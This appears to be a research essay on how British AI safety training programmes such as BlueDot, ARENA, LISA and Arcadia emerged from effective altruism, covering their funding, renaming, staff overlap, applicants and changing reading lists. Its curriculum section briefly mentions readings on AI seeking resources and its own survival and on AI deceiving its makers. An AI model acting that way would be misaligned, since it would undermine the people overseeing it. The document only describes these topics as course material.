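| BlueDot Impact | June 2022 | $2,009,000 | General support, to help grow the EA community |
| BlueDot Impact | June 2023 | £300,000 | General support, to help grow the community working on global catastrophic risks |
| BlueDot Impact | Aug 2024 | £3,867,018, later reduced | General support for online courses |
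| BlueDot Impact | 2025 | $25,649,888 | General support, to build a workforce for the AI transition |
| LISA | Probably Nov 2023 | $237,000 | General support |
| LISA | July 2024 | £563,600 | General support |
| LISA | Mar 2025 | £1,268,000 | General support |
| ARENA | July 2024 | £245,895 | Training engineers for AI alignment |
| ARENA | 2025 | £817,200 | Training engineers for AI alignment |

The three grants to the London body show the change most clearly. The first, $445,000 in November 2022, was for EA groups at the London School of Economics, King's College and other London universities. The second, a year later, was for "effective altruism and AI safety groups" at four of them, plus a coworking space, according to Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact — University Group Support*. The third, in October 2024, covered the LEAH office, EA groups in London, and AI safety projects including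 LASR Labs and Safe AI London, according to Good Ventures' *Arcadia Impact — EA and AI Group Support in London*.

Open Philanthropy added AI safety to the list in 2023 and gave it more prominence in 2024, but never removed EA. Between those two grants, the funding grew from about $405,000 to $1.64 million. There is no public breakdown of the increase, but much of it probably went to AI work, since LASR Labs was a new full-time programme and student groups cost little to run.

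The first of the three grants also counts against a simple version of the funder explanation. In the month FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy gave $445,000 to a body with "Effective Altruism" in its name, for effective altruist organising. The next month it gave Effective Ventures over $11 million. It evidently didn't require grantees to drop the label, and the renewals to Arcadia carry no condition about names either.

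A funder can influence applicants without setting conditions. Anyone applying for a renewal in 2023 could see that funding for AI safety was growing faster than funding for EA groups, and would plan accordingly. The two kinds of funding had also existed side by side for some time. In October 2022, before FTX's bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy gave $457,380 to Conjecture, a London AI company, to host a MATS programme in the city, and classed the grant as work on AI risk. Money for AI safety was therefore already available in London without the EA label, and each new organisation had to decide which budget suited it.

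### The funder's own categories changed

The shift away from EA in BlueDot's grants partly reflects changes in the funder's categories. Good Ventures lists the $2,009,000 granted in 2022 as part of Open Philanthropy's work on "growing and empowering the EA community". Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* places the next grant under work on the community of people reducing global catastrophic risks. By 2024 the category was "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

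BlueDot was running much the same kind of course in June 2023 as a year earlier, but Open Philanthropy had renamed its own programme, which changed the description of everyone it funded. The name BlueDot may have been added to the first record later, since Erwan and his colleagues founded the organisation two months after the award.

By 2025 BlueDot's work had changed as well as the category. Open Philanthropy described the 2024 grant as support for courses that help people "increase the impact of their careers", language close to that of 80,000 Hours. According to Good Ventures, it described the later and much larger grant as support for an organisation building the workforce needed to "safely navigate transformative AI". Comparing only the first and last of these descriptions would exaggerate how sharply BlueDot changed, because in 2022 it was already running the AI safety course that is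 still the core of its work.

The other London programmes needed less relabelling. Open Philanthropy listed its $237,000 grant to LISA under potential risks from advanced AI and described a research centre supporting London's AI safety community. In its 2025 grant to ARENA, it described the programme exactly as it had before, as a way for talented people to learn the engineering needed for technical alignment roles. EA appears in neither description.

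### What the four explanations can account for

The order of events suggests that different explanations apply to different organisations. BlueDot's founders wanted another name before any of the four developments except the funder's interest in AI, which was already several years old. ARENA and LISA began in 2023 as AI safety bodies and had no earlier name to drop. FTX may have given them one more reason to leave EA out, but the demand for AI safety training would probably have led to the same names.

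The FTX scandal is a more plausible reason for the name changes at Arcadia and Meridian than for the others. Both changed an explicitly EA name after the scandal while continuing the same work. But both waited a long time to do it, and by November 2023 the name "London EA Hub" also fit Arcadia's mix of projects less well each month. Only a founder's account of the decision could show how much each motive mattered.

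Open Philanthropy's preference better explains how the programmes grew than why they changed their names. Arcadia might well have changed its name without Open Philanthropy's money and remained a small body supporting student groups. With the money, it grew, and most of its staff came to work on AI.

### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

On 18 November 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) presented the change as the next step in its original plan to advise many donors. For its first decade, Open Philanthropy worked mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024, and more than twice that amount in 2025 by November. Outsiders still thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same organisation.

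Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) also gives smaller reasons. Staff had chosen "Open" in 2014 to signal openness to many causes and an unusual degree of transparency. They then published notes of nearly every conversation with an expert, and even wrote candidly about the possible downsides of people they had just hired, but they couldn't keep this up as the organisation grew. People also confused the organisation with better-known ones. Some journalists arrived at meetings thinking it was part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees thought it belonged to George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

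The leadership discussed the question in February 2025 and decided to keep the old name unless they found one they loved. A naming agency then suggested "Coefficient", a number that multiplies whatever stands next to it. The "co" stands for collaboration and "efficient" for cost-effectiveness. Some effective altruists found the name clunky. One of them pointed out that the names of famous podcasts rarely describe their content, and that people manage well once they have heard a description.

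Coefficient Giving's change of name does not seem to be another case of a body stepping away from effective altruism. A journalist described the funder as "inescapably associated" with the movement in QOSHE's *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), a copy of a Vox interview, but its old name hadn't mentioned EA either. Staff answered "Nope" to an anticipated question about whether the relationship with EA would change, and said they would go on funding organisations such as the Centre for Effective Altruism. The funder still picks causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, the criteria that led effective altruists to AI in the first place. It may have wanted to look less like EA to new donors, but the people involved gave other reasons, which are enough to explain the change.

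The reorganisation behind the new name may matter more to the London programmes. Coefficient Giving turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join. It split the work of its capacity-building team, which had supported most of the British bodies, between a fund for navigating transformative AI and one for global catastrophic risks more generally, but the team's members and work stayed the same. EA community projects concerned with catastrophic risks now come under the second fund.

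### Relying on one funder

Coefficient Giving provides a very large share of the money. Arcadia's October 2024 grant was about the size of its annual core budget. The $1.65 million grant in Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* would pay for about sixteen months of the basic office that LISA's founders had planned. Open Philanthropy also recommended £640,000 over two years for a coworking space run by LISA.

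The four recorded grants to BlueDot come to about $30.5 million, which would have been some 87% of everything it had received when it gave its total as $35 million. That total has since about doubled, so how reliant BlueDot remains depends on who supplied the difference.

Grant amounts can also change after they are announced. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* lists the August 2024 grant as £3,867,018 over two years, or nearly $5 million. The funder changed the amount in February 2025, and Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* now lists $2,468,511, almost exactly half. The reason is probably harmless, since the new three-year grant could have replaced the second year of the old one. According to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*, the funder also updated the amount of ARENA's 2025 grant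 in May of that year, so £817,200 may not be what ARENA received.

Under this arrangement, many programmes could lose their funding at the same time. If Coefficient Giving decided that Britain had enough AI safety training, LISA and the programmes in its office would run short in the same year and couldn't easily help one another. Something similar happened to the Future Fund's grantees in 2022. Good Ventures' wealth is of a different kind from FTX's, and Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to giving away the vast majority of it in their lifetimes, so a sudden collapse is unlikely and a change of priorities is more plausible.

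Relying on one funder also means that if its small team is wrong about which skills the field needs, several programmes will train people in the wrong ones, and a critic with a better plan will have few other places to apply. The EA NYC organiser who objected to the working group suspected that an earlier decision to split community-building grants into longtermist and global health sides had shaped EA groups more than any other structural choice.

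One defence of the arrangement is that without it there would probably have been fewer programmes in 2023. The Future Fund had closed, and no other donor was offering money on the same scale. A grantmaker that renews its support every year also lets an organisation hire people on proper contracts.

New donors might reduce the risk, and Coefficient Giving offers to build separate lists of grants for donors in areas where it thinks more varied funding is especially important. So far, new donors have mostly been interested in other causes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million on Open Philanthropy's advice over two years, mostly to global health. The two largest joint funds are $125 million for lead poisoning and $120 million for economic growth and scientific progress.

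If many outside donors join the AI fund, they may have their own preferences about names. A technology executive who wants more alignment researchers has much more reason to fund ARENA than a reading group about effective charities. Arcadia's EA groups would then depend even more on the fund for catastrophic risks, and on Good Ventures still wanting to support them.

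## Did the same people run and enter the programmes?

The programmes share people as well as a funder. Most of the leaders of BlueDot and Arcadia had worked with effective altruism groups, and several of the people who set up LISA were also running the programmes that moved into it. Entrants' links to effective altruism are harder to trace, because the programmes publish a good deal about entrants' degrees and jobs but very little about those links.

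### How the leaders came to AI safety

| Person | Position | Known link to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Dewi Erwan | Co-founder of BlueDot | Ran courses for EA Cambridge |
| Jamie Bernardi | Co-founder of BlueDot | Ran EA Cambridge's AI safety course |
| Will Saunter | Co-founder of BlueDot | Probably worked with EA Cambridge |
| Joe Hardie | Co-director of Arcadia | Started the EA group at Sussex University |
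| Callum McDougall | Founder of ARENA, adviser to LISA | Has an EA Forum account |
| James Fox | LISA's founding team, former director of ARENA | Not stated |
| Ryan Kidd | Co-executive director of MATS, LISA's founding team | Discovered EA during his doctorate |

Hardie is the clearest case. He told Gaspar that the idea of doing good with his career motivated him to start the Sussex group, and that running it made him realise he might suit this kind of work full-time. He went straight from the group to the London EA Hub. Erwan's path from the Cambridge group to BlueDot was similar.

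Bernardi doesn't mention effective altruism in his account of his career. He had friends at St John's College who liked to think about problems that other people overlooked. His first job, at the Cambridge company Audio Analytic, involved teaching computers to recognise sounds such as breaking glass. His project with the Future of Humanity Institute was a "pessimistic" learning algorithm, which assumes the worst and asks a human for help when its next action might do harm. He hoped to do a PhD, but took over the AI safety course in 2021 instead.

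That institute was part of the EA world in Oxford, and the course belonged to EA Cambridge, so Bernardi was working among effective altruists whether or not he called himself one. He was writing for his old college's alumni, many of whom wouldn't have known the term "effective altruism". He also described BlueDot's mission as solving the world's "most pressing but neglected problems", which echoes EA's focus on neglected causes. The article mentions Saunter, another St John's graduate, only as a co-founder, but he presumably worked with the Cambridge group too, because BlueDot's founding team split off from it.

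Kidd trained as a quantum physicist in Australia. In BlueDot Impact's podcast episode *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, he says that discovering effective altruism during his doctorate redirected his career. He decided he would achieve more by building up the field than by publishing papers. MATS has since grown from 15 scholars to 175 fellows, and he plans to make it another ten times larger.

It is harder to tell whether McDougall and Fox came to AI safety through effective altruism. McDougall's biography on the EA Forum lists ARENA, about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and his present work at Google DeepMind, but no EA group. The records of Fox's roles at ARENA and LISA don't show how he came to the subject.

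Four of the seven therefore have a documented past in effective altruism, and three of those four worked with an EA group. The other three may have a past in EA that they haven't mentioned. After FTX collapsed, people had a reason to leave EA out of their professional biographies, and many people leave out student societies anyway. None of this shows what any of the seven believes today, since people can drift away from the movement after running a group, or agree with it without ever joining one.

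### LISA's founders and their tenants

Fox and colleagues named a team of six and an advisory board of five. The advisers match LISA's five early tenants almost exactly:

- Marius Hobbhahn ran Apollo Research.
- Jessica Rumbelow ran Leap Labs.
- Jamie Bernardi was a co-founder of BlueDot.
- Callum McDougall had founded ARENA.
- Henry Sleight worked on MATS.

LISA's team also included people from MATS. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, covers a round with 63 scholars and 20 mentors. Three of its eight co-authors were among LISA's eleven named people: Sleight from the board, and Kidd and Christian Smith from the team. Fox, another team member, directed ARENA for its fourth run, in LISA's office in autumn 2024, and has advised ARENA since.

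People have kept moving between the programmes. Erwan now leads a MATS stream for people who want to start an AI safety company or a large field-building project, according to MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*. Hobbhahn has spoken at each of ARENA's last four runs, and Arcadia has sent a speaker to each of the last three. Liza Tennant took ARENA's course in spring 2025, became a researcher at Google DeepMind, and came back to speak at the next three runs. LASR Labs lists Coefficient Giving, its funder, among the places where its alumni have found work.

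Some of this overlap would happen in any small field. A shared office has good reason to put its tenants on its board, and a course about AI evaluations has good reason to invite the head of a company that does them. But the arrangement means the people who judged applications to LISA were often running the programmes applicants had come through.

BlueDot, ARENA and LISA all have names without "effective altruism" in them. Bernardi and McDougall were advising LISA when it published its plans, so the three names may partly reflect the judgement of the same few people. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general pressure to avoid the label than three independent choices would be.

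LISA's closest ties were to MATS, which was itself an AI safety programme. LISA's founders brought MATS's experience of choosing researchers and its contacts among mentors. Continuity with the older EA route is clearer at BlueDot and Arcadia, where people who had worked with the groups went on to lead the new organisations.

### ARENA's applicants, run by run

ARENA publishes more about its entrants than the other programmes do. Its third run, in early 2024, had 11 participants. The fourth had three times as many, and later runs have had around 30, while applications have risen.

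| Run | Applications | Participants at the end | Applications per participant | Confirmed AI safety jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, autumn 2024 | About 350 | 33 | 11 | 4 |
| Fifth, spring 2025 | About 350 | 28 | 13 | 8, most of them held beforehand |
| Sixth, autumn 2025 | About 280 | 27 | 10 | 4 |
| Seventh, early 2026 | About 370 | 29 | 13 | None reported |
| Eighth, summer 2026 | 571 | 26 | 22 | 6, all held beforehand |

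So in the summer of 2026 about one applicant in 22 finished the course. ARENA reports 30 offers in one place and 35 in another. The larger figure fits its other numbers, because eight of the people selected couldn't come and 27 started, one of whom left partway through. With 35 offers, about one applicant in 16 got one; with 30, about one in 19 did. ARENA has also given two counts of applications for its fifth run, roughly 350 in its report on that run and 330 in a later one, but the difference is too small to matter much.

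Applications to ARENA rose by about half between its seventh and eighth runs. More people may have become interested in AI safety, or more may have heard of ARENA, whose mailing list keeps growing. Applications for the ninth run, scheduled for October 2026, should help show whether the increase lasts.

### Who got in

The mix of backgrounds has changed from run to run. According to ARENA, ten of the 33 participants in autumn 2024 had worked as software engineers for more than four years. When the summer 2026 course began, only one of the 26 participants was working as a software engineer. Eight were doctoral students, and another eight came from AI safety jobs, independent research or fellowships. Two were undergraduates or master's students, one worked in cybersecurity, and ARENA classed the other six as "other". Twelve of the 26 held or were studying for a doctorate, in subjects including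 epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

The eight people with earlier AI safety experience aren't good evidence of a trend. ARENA counted eight alignment researchers in its fifth run, one in its sixth and three in its seventh, though it changed the category slightly each time. Each run has fewer than 35 people, so a few people's decisions can change the count substantially.

Participants also vary a lot in age. ARENA's sixth run included an 18-year-old student and a 53-year-old with a career in software and management consulting. ARENA described most people in the seventh as between their mid-twenties and early thirties. Rose's respondents had been younger, but Rose asked about their first encounter with EA ideas, while ARENA reports the ages of people who are ready for a technical course. Some of ARENA's thirty-year-olds may have heard about AI risk in a student society ten years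 earlier.

ARENA's participants also come from many countries. Those in summer 2026 came from Britain, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina, and earlier runs drew people from Kenya, South Korea and the Philippines. ARENA doesn't publish its participants' universities, so we can't tell whether a few famous ones still dominate, as they did among Rose's respondents.

ARENA looks for people who are likely to go into safety work and who have technical ability, above all in Python. Candidates submit a written application, take a coding test and have an interview. After the fourth run, ARENA withheld some details of how it selects people so that later applicants couldn't exploit them. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check how the organisers judge whether somebody is likely to go into safety work. Someone who had spent two years in an EA group might find it easier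 to show a commitment to safety work than someone who had read the same papers alone.

ARENA describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme", and its participants' answers support this. On the first day of each of the last five runs, their average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them was between 7.4 and 8.3 out of 10. They had already encountered the subject elsewhere, and knowing where would show whether EA groups still bring people into the field.

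### Where the programmes looked for applicants

ARENA advertises in what it calls "relatively narrow channels": the 80,000 Hours job board, established AI safety channels such as Slack groups, and its own mailing list. It also posts calls for applicants on the EA Forum, as it did for its seventh run. The organisers want to reach people who already know something about AI safety, and these are easy places to find them. A cybersecurity specialist who reads none of these channels would probably hear of the course only through a friend.

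LASR Labs had about 500 applicants for one round in 2025. Most people on the programme already knew AI safety well. Hardie told Gaspar this might be because of where LASR advertised, and said the programme was open to talented people who hadn't thought much about the subject. Reaching them would mean advertising elsewhere, which LASR has little need to do when it can fill its places from 500 applications.

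Arcadia's engineering taskforce, ASET, relied on contacts even more. Hardie described the application process for its first round as "pretty closed". The taskforce brought new people into the field, but somebody at Arcadia had already met most of them. Some people took part in both ASET and LASR. Arcadia planned to advertise ASET more widely.

By contrast, most participants in Impact Research Groups, Arcadia's student programme, haven't engaged much with the ideas before. Hardie said somebody who puts reasonable effort into the application has a good chance of getting in. Some participants have gone on to help organise groups at their universities, and others have joined Arcadia's other programmes. Because the programme takes beginners and covers several causes, it is the closest thing in London to the old route.

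For its summer 2023 round, MATS tried to recruit more widely by advertising on Twitter and getting a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It expected the average quality of applicants to fall as a result, but it hadn't yet seen a large influx from those sources. It also advertised more to AI safety student groups because they had grown, which let it reach students without relying on a society with an EA name.

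By 2026 MATS was also recruiting through channels with no link to either movement. It advertised its summer round, which offered a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks, on Corpora, a mailing list for people who study language using large collections of text. The application link included a label identifying the list, so MATS can presumably count how many people arrive that way. Such counts for all its channels would be more informative about recruitment than anything the British programmes have published.

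### What the job results measure

Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's eighth run, six had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months. All six had secured these jobs before the course began, so ARENA acknowledges that it can't take credit for them. Another six were in a hiring process, eight were applying, five planned to apply later, and one intended to work where AI safety and biosecurity overlap.

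The same was true of most of the eight jobs after the fifth run. Those participants took the course mainly to get better at work they had already lined up. For them, ARENA was more like training for new employees than a way into the field.

These counts come from a survey on the last day, which is too early to show much. A software engineer who starts applying for jobs in the final week may get one three months later, and ARENA's end-of-course reports won't include it. A better test would follow people for a year or two and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

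ARENA also considers it a good result when people discover that the work doesn't suit them. After the fourth run, two participants were less certain about AI safety than when they started. ARENA called this a comparatively low-cost way to test one's fit, but a reader objected that five weeks with all expenses paid wasn't cheap compared with a weekend hackathon. The objection has some force if the main benefit is learning whether the work suits you. But most participants end the course more confident, and average confidence rose from 7.4 to 8.7 in the eighth run, the largest rise ARENA has recorded in recent runs.

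MATS has followed its alumni for longer. In early to mid 2024, it got answers from 72 people, 46% of those who had taken part in its first four programmes. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person was working on making AI more capable. People who had left the field were probably less likely to reply, so the true share working on alignment is probably between about 36%, if none of those who didn't answer worked on it, and the 78% found among those who did answer.

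That 29% also shows that many trained people were still living on grants. LISA's founders wanted to house these people.

### Hearing about a course, holding EA views and calling oneself an EA

People who say that AI safety courses are full of effective altruists, or no longer are, are usually talking about one of three things: whether entrants heard of the course through an EA channel, whether they hold views common among effective altruists, or whether they would call themselves effective altruists. An entrant can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

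A cybersecurity specialist who wants a more useful job might search the web and find ARENA on the job board of 80,000 Hours, which effective altruists founded. She may never have compared AI with malaria as problems to work on, and may have no opinion about people in the far future. A linguist might see the MATS notice on Corpora, which has no EA connection, yet give a tenth of his income to charity and have attended EA Global twice. A third person might accept every argument in an EA reading list but dislike the movement too much to use its name.

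There is fairly good evidence of where ARENA and LASR advertise. Both use the EA Forum, and ARENA names the 80,000 Hours job board first among its recruitment channels. But neither gives the share of applicants who came from each source, so the job board could supply half of ARENA's applicants or a twentieth. ARENA's mailing list may matter more by now, and nobody outside ARENA knows how its subscribers found it.

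There is almost no direct evidence about whether participants share effective altruist views. The programmes select people who believe that AI safety is worth working on, but people outside effective altruism can believe that too. A nurse could, for example, after reading about deepfakes and taking a BlueDot course. To identify who shares EA views, researchers would have to ask participants about something else, such as whether it is right to compare causes by how much good each extra pound does, or how much the welfare of future generations should count.

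ARENA's lists of participants' occupations come closest to evidence about identity. One of the 29 participants in the seventh run worked in EA field-building, and the list for the eighth has no such category. The lists only record jobs, though, so an engineer who founded an EA group at university would appear as an engineer.

Surveys of effective altruists can't fill the gap, because they leave out everyone who took an AI course and never joined the movement. They do show that coming through 80,000 Hours is a poor guide to someone's commitment. In one 2024 survey, 59.2% of respondents said that 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, including 62.1% of the highly engaged and 55.8% of the less engaged. The differences were much larger for personal contact (60.9% against 26.5%) and EA Global (24.9% against 3.3%). On this evidence, knowing that several of an ARENA participant's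 friends were effective altruists would be a much better guide to her commitment than knowing that she found the programme through 80,000 Hours.

The survey is biased in the same direction, since nearly a fifth of its respondents found it through 80,000 Hours. Without them, the share who credited the organisation falls to 53.2%.

BlueDot matters most here because it trains by far the most people and takes them earliest. It has published how many participants it has had and, for the 2022 alignment course, how many later worked on AI safety. It doesn't seem to have published how participants heard of it or whether they had any involvement with effective altruism, so the evidence about entrants comes mainly from small programmes that admit people at a later stage.

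The missing data would be easy to collect, and ARENA already has its participants fill in a form every evening. A programme could ask every applicant where they heard of it, whether they had ever belonged to an EA group, and whether they would call themselves an effective altruist, and could keep the answers from the people making admissions decisions. Without answers from rejected applicants, it couldn't tell whether effective altruists apply in larger numbers or are more likely to get in.

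## Did the culture carry over?

People can keep the same funder, colleagues and office while the culture around them changes. Culture is easier to test by looking at things an outsider could observe: the words people use, what they read, what they eat, what they give away, where they discuss their work, and whether they still compare causes.

By those signs, the British programmes have kept the movement's online forums, its way of judging results and its worry about catastrophe. They have mostly dropped the name "effective altruism" and, except at Arcadia and Meridian, mostly stopped comparing causes. Hardly anyone has recorded anything about food or giving.

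### A retreat after the new name

The most detailed complaint that EA culture is being lost is a 2025 EA Forum essay by a long-standing effective altruist. It describes a retreat run by a former local EA group that had taken a neutral name but kept roughly the same causes. The author guessed that three or four of the roughly 25 attendees were vegetarian or vegan, and would have expected 17 or 18 (about 70%) based on retreats before 2023.

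Someone gave a short talk on earning to give at a retreat where almost everything else was about technical AI safety or AI policy. Most of the audience nodded, a few asked questions such as whether the government should be doing this instead, and a few seemed mildly offended. The author had expected hard questions about which charities do the most good, but people seemed unsure whether any charity works.

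The author calls the episode fictionalised and doesn't place it in Britain, so it isn't evidence about London or Cambridge. It's also the impression of one insider who openly prefers the older culture. An organiser could easily check whether it holds more widely by counting the vegetarian meals at a few retreats, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

The author accepts that many people have good reasons to keep effective altruism in the background, since the label has unwelcome associations and AI safety needs allies who would never join a niche moral movement. But the author fears that influence, which was meant to be a means of doing good, will become the end. On this account, organisations founded by effective altruists take up safer questions to gain credibility and recruit impressive people without explaining their deeper aims. They expect to use their standing later, when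 there is a real chance to reduce existential risk, but by then their staff may no longer want to.

BlueDot is the main example. The author complained that a summary reading in its curriculum covered discrimination, copyright infringement and faulty self-driving cars before what they considered real risks. The author had also several times met people who had finished the course and seemed not to know that anyone worried about existential risk.

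The author also saw 80,000 Hours' turn to AI as a sign that leading effective altruists thought they had finished comparing causes. Some people defend the change as more honest, since organisers had long measured their success by how many people went into AI. The author thought this defence assumed what it needed to prove. If the aim was for people to do the most good, someone with a gift for animal welfare work might do more good there than in AI, and a newcomer might find a mistake in the case for AI.

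The author's best practical argument is that people who regularly have to explain why an AI project matters more than factory farming, or than children dying of preventable diseases, will find it harder to get by on vague claims. This is probably true, but people in the older culture often justified such comparisons by multiplying guesses, as Wiblin did, so comparing causes didn't guarantee careful thinking.

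The author didn't think things had reached a crisis, and admitted to the opposite fault of caring more about the idea of effective altruism than about its results.

### Three ways to lose sight of the aim

A reader of the essay distinguished three kinds of drift:

- People never stop gathering influence. They still want to reduce existential risk, but there is always another contact to make, and the moment to act passes.
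- People's values change a little with each compromise. The reader borrowed a 2012 story by the blogger Scott Alexander in which Gandhi accepts money to take a pill that makes him slightly less opposed to murder, and then minds the next pill less. An organisation can go the same way if it hires outsiders for their expertise, its most committed staff dislike the change and leave, and the next hires move it further.
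- People follow status. Among effective altruists, a frugal person who works on existential risk is admired. Elsewhere people admire large, prestigious projects and work on whatever is in the news, so somebody who moves in wider circles may start doing that.

The reader guessed that the third kind was the most common but didn't conclude that organisations should stay small. The essayist thought all three were happening and making one another worse.

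Each kind would leave different signs. BlueDot plans to more than double its staff within a year, and growth like that could cause the second kind, which one could look for by seeing who leaves. The third should show up in what a course teaches, where the evidence is better.

### The words in ARENA's reports

ARENA never had an EA name, so changes in its vocabulary can't be a by-product of a renaming. O'Rourke and McDougall posted their 2023 report on the EA Forum and wrote of "other EA groups" that might run similar courses, implying that ARENA was one. They had already heard from several European EA organisers at the EAGx conference in Berlin.

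ARENA posted its report about the summer 2026 run to LessWrong, a forum used by "rationalists", a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings and overlaps heavily with EA. The organisers don't mention effective altruism in it, but they thank Coefficient Giving and say they advertise on the 80,000 Hours job board.

Some of the older vocabulary survives. In both reports the organisers discuss ARENA's "counterfactual" effect, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. In 2026 they counted two hiring processes as "counterfactual placements" because both had begun through the course, and claimed no credit for six jobs that participants already had. Economists use the same term, so its use doesn't prove EA influence. But few course organisers volunteer reasons to discount their own results, as effective altruists have long asked charities to do.

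In 2026, one of 26 participants also said they had enjoyed spending five weeks with "value-aligned people". Effective altruists use this phrase for people who share their aims, though the aim ARENA's participants shared was AI safety.

ARENA also changed in a way unrelated to the EA label. In 2023 one of its three goals was to improve participants' "inside views", meaning conclusions about AI risk that they had reached by their own reasoning rather than taken from experts. The organisers ran reading groups and talks for this, and noted that there was no correct belief to aim at. In 2026 they judged the course by whether it found strong participants, taught them well, introduced them to the community and advanced their careers. That list doesn't include forming independent views, though participants may well still do so informally. One participant in 2026 valued finding out "what people seem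 to think is important", which is useful for a newcomer but nearly the opposite of forming an inside view.

### BlueDot's reading list, then and now

The first half of the syllabus in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* covered why AGI might be dangerous, and the second half covered technical proposals. Much of the reading came from a small circle of writers. Participants read a chapter of *Superintelligence* in which Nick Bostrom argues that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek resources and its own survival. They also read Joe Carlsmith's *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, an explanation of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's approach and, in the governance week, an account of Open Philanthropy's own grants.

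Readers of the EA Forum could get the syllabus changed. Someone who had taken the first round pointed out that the core readings on misalignment assumed AGI would pursue large-scale goals. This participant had assumed the same until they read an essay by Ngo during that round and learned that it wasn't a logical necessity. Ngo agreed and swapped in Carlsmith's paper, which argues the point.

BlueDot has since split this material between courses, and its introduction is now BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*.

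| | AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2021–22 | AGI Strategy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for | People with technical backgrounds | Anyone |
| Opens with | What AGI is and when it might arrive | What future participants want |
| Dangers | Misaligned goals, deception by AI, a sudden speeding-up of progress | Concentration of power, gradual disempowerment, pandemics, collapse of infrastructure |
| Responses | Training methods, interpretability, a week on governance | Preventing dangerous training, limiting capabilities, withstanding attacks |
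| Ranking of problems | No session | 35 minutes on which threats to put first |

Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over work and decisions. The four dangers that participants can choose to study in depth don't include an AI that deceives its makers, although the course may cover it elsewhere, and BlueDot teaches alignment separately. The new list covers more of what a civil servant might be asked to deal with.

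It is still a list of catastrophes. Participants also spend about an hour on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. Anyone who finished this version would very likely learn that some people fear disaster, so the graduates in the 2025 essay may have taken an earlier version or skipped much of the reading. After the summer 2021 round, a few participants had made the opposite complaint to EA Cambridge, that the readings were too "philosophical" and should say more about current problems with AI. A summary that starts with discrimination and copyright would suit them.

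### Ranking threats instead of causes

BlueDot's introductory course doesn't ask newcomers to weigh AI against malaria as a cause, and the 2021–22 syllabus had no session on that either. Many participants had probably already done so, since EA Cambridge advertised the 2021 round on a mailing list for EA groups as well as on AI safety lists. It offered applicants a free book through EA Books Direct and hoped that learning more about AI would help effective altruists prioritise causes better. For the next round, facilitators could have their £800 paid straight to EA Cambridge or EA Funds, so the organisers presumably expected some of them to donate it.

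BlueDot Impact now tells applicants that they will leave with a view on "which problems matter most" and which path suits their skills, whether technical research, governance, biosecurity or starting something new. This is the old EA career method, in which people rank problems and then look for one that fits them, applied to a much shorter list that leaves out global health and animal welfare.

The teaching method has changed less than the reading list. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is aimed at people such as lawyers, diplomats and journalists, and takes about 40 hours over six units. Participants still read beforehand and meet in small groups, and they are expected to come ready to "defend and revise" their views. Effective altruists value that habit highly, though it is expected in any good university seminar too.

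### Where people talk

People still discuss these courses on the EA Forum. Someone who had not got into a BlueDot cohort posted *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum* to find others to study the syllabus with. They had recently hosted a day of an AI safety hackathon in London. *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, by a graduate who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, praised the course for treating AGI as a problem of incentives and institutions as well as a technical one. Both people knew the forum well enough to post there, so their posts are weak evidence about the thousands of participants who never do.

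Staff also pick up the funder's habits through grant paperwork. Hardie told Gaspar that an Open Philanthropy post on explaining one's reasoning openly had helped Arcadia write its funding applications. People who join Arcadia from outside the movement will learn to write that way too, at least for grant renewals.

London's two shared offices differ in atmosphere. Gaspar, who uses LEAH, described LISA as larger and busier with programmes, and LEAH as smaller, warmer and "a bit more EA", with a "classic hummus-bread energy". That is presumably a joke about the vegan food at EA events. LEAH's mix of users fits this description, as it includes people working on animal welfare, biosecurity, AI safety, EA movement-building and a little global health.

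Hardie didn't describe the difference in those terms. He said LISA hosts many programmes, while LEAH tries to keep its costs low, and that the two offices' users overlap a good deal. If so, the same person may spend one day in a more EA setting and the next in a less EA one.

LISA also associates openly with the movement. It scheduled a talk with William MacAskill to follow EA Global in London in May 2026, and 127 people signed up. The event page introduced him as a co-founder of effective altruism and listed the organisations he had helped to start. But the advertised subjects were the character of AI systems, coups carried out with AI, deals with AIs, and life after AGI, rather than causes such as malaria.

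### How closed is the field?

Shakeel Hashim, a former head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, hosted that evening. He now edits Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, which had published one of the sharper critiques of this social world five months earlier.

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Celia Ford argued that AI safety researchers had built their own substitute for academia, with separate training, funding and places to publish. They can work quickly because they don't need to vet people they already know or wait months for reviewers before posting on LessWrong, but outsiders rarely check their work. Ford named MATS and ARENA among the programmes that depend on a "tight circle of EA-aligned donors", and said that colleagues in London and the San Francisco Bay Area are often also friends, housemates or partners. The article discloses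 that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

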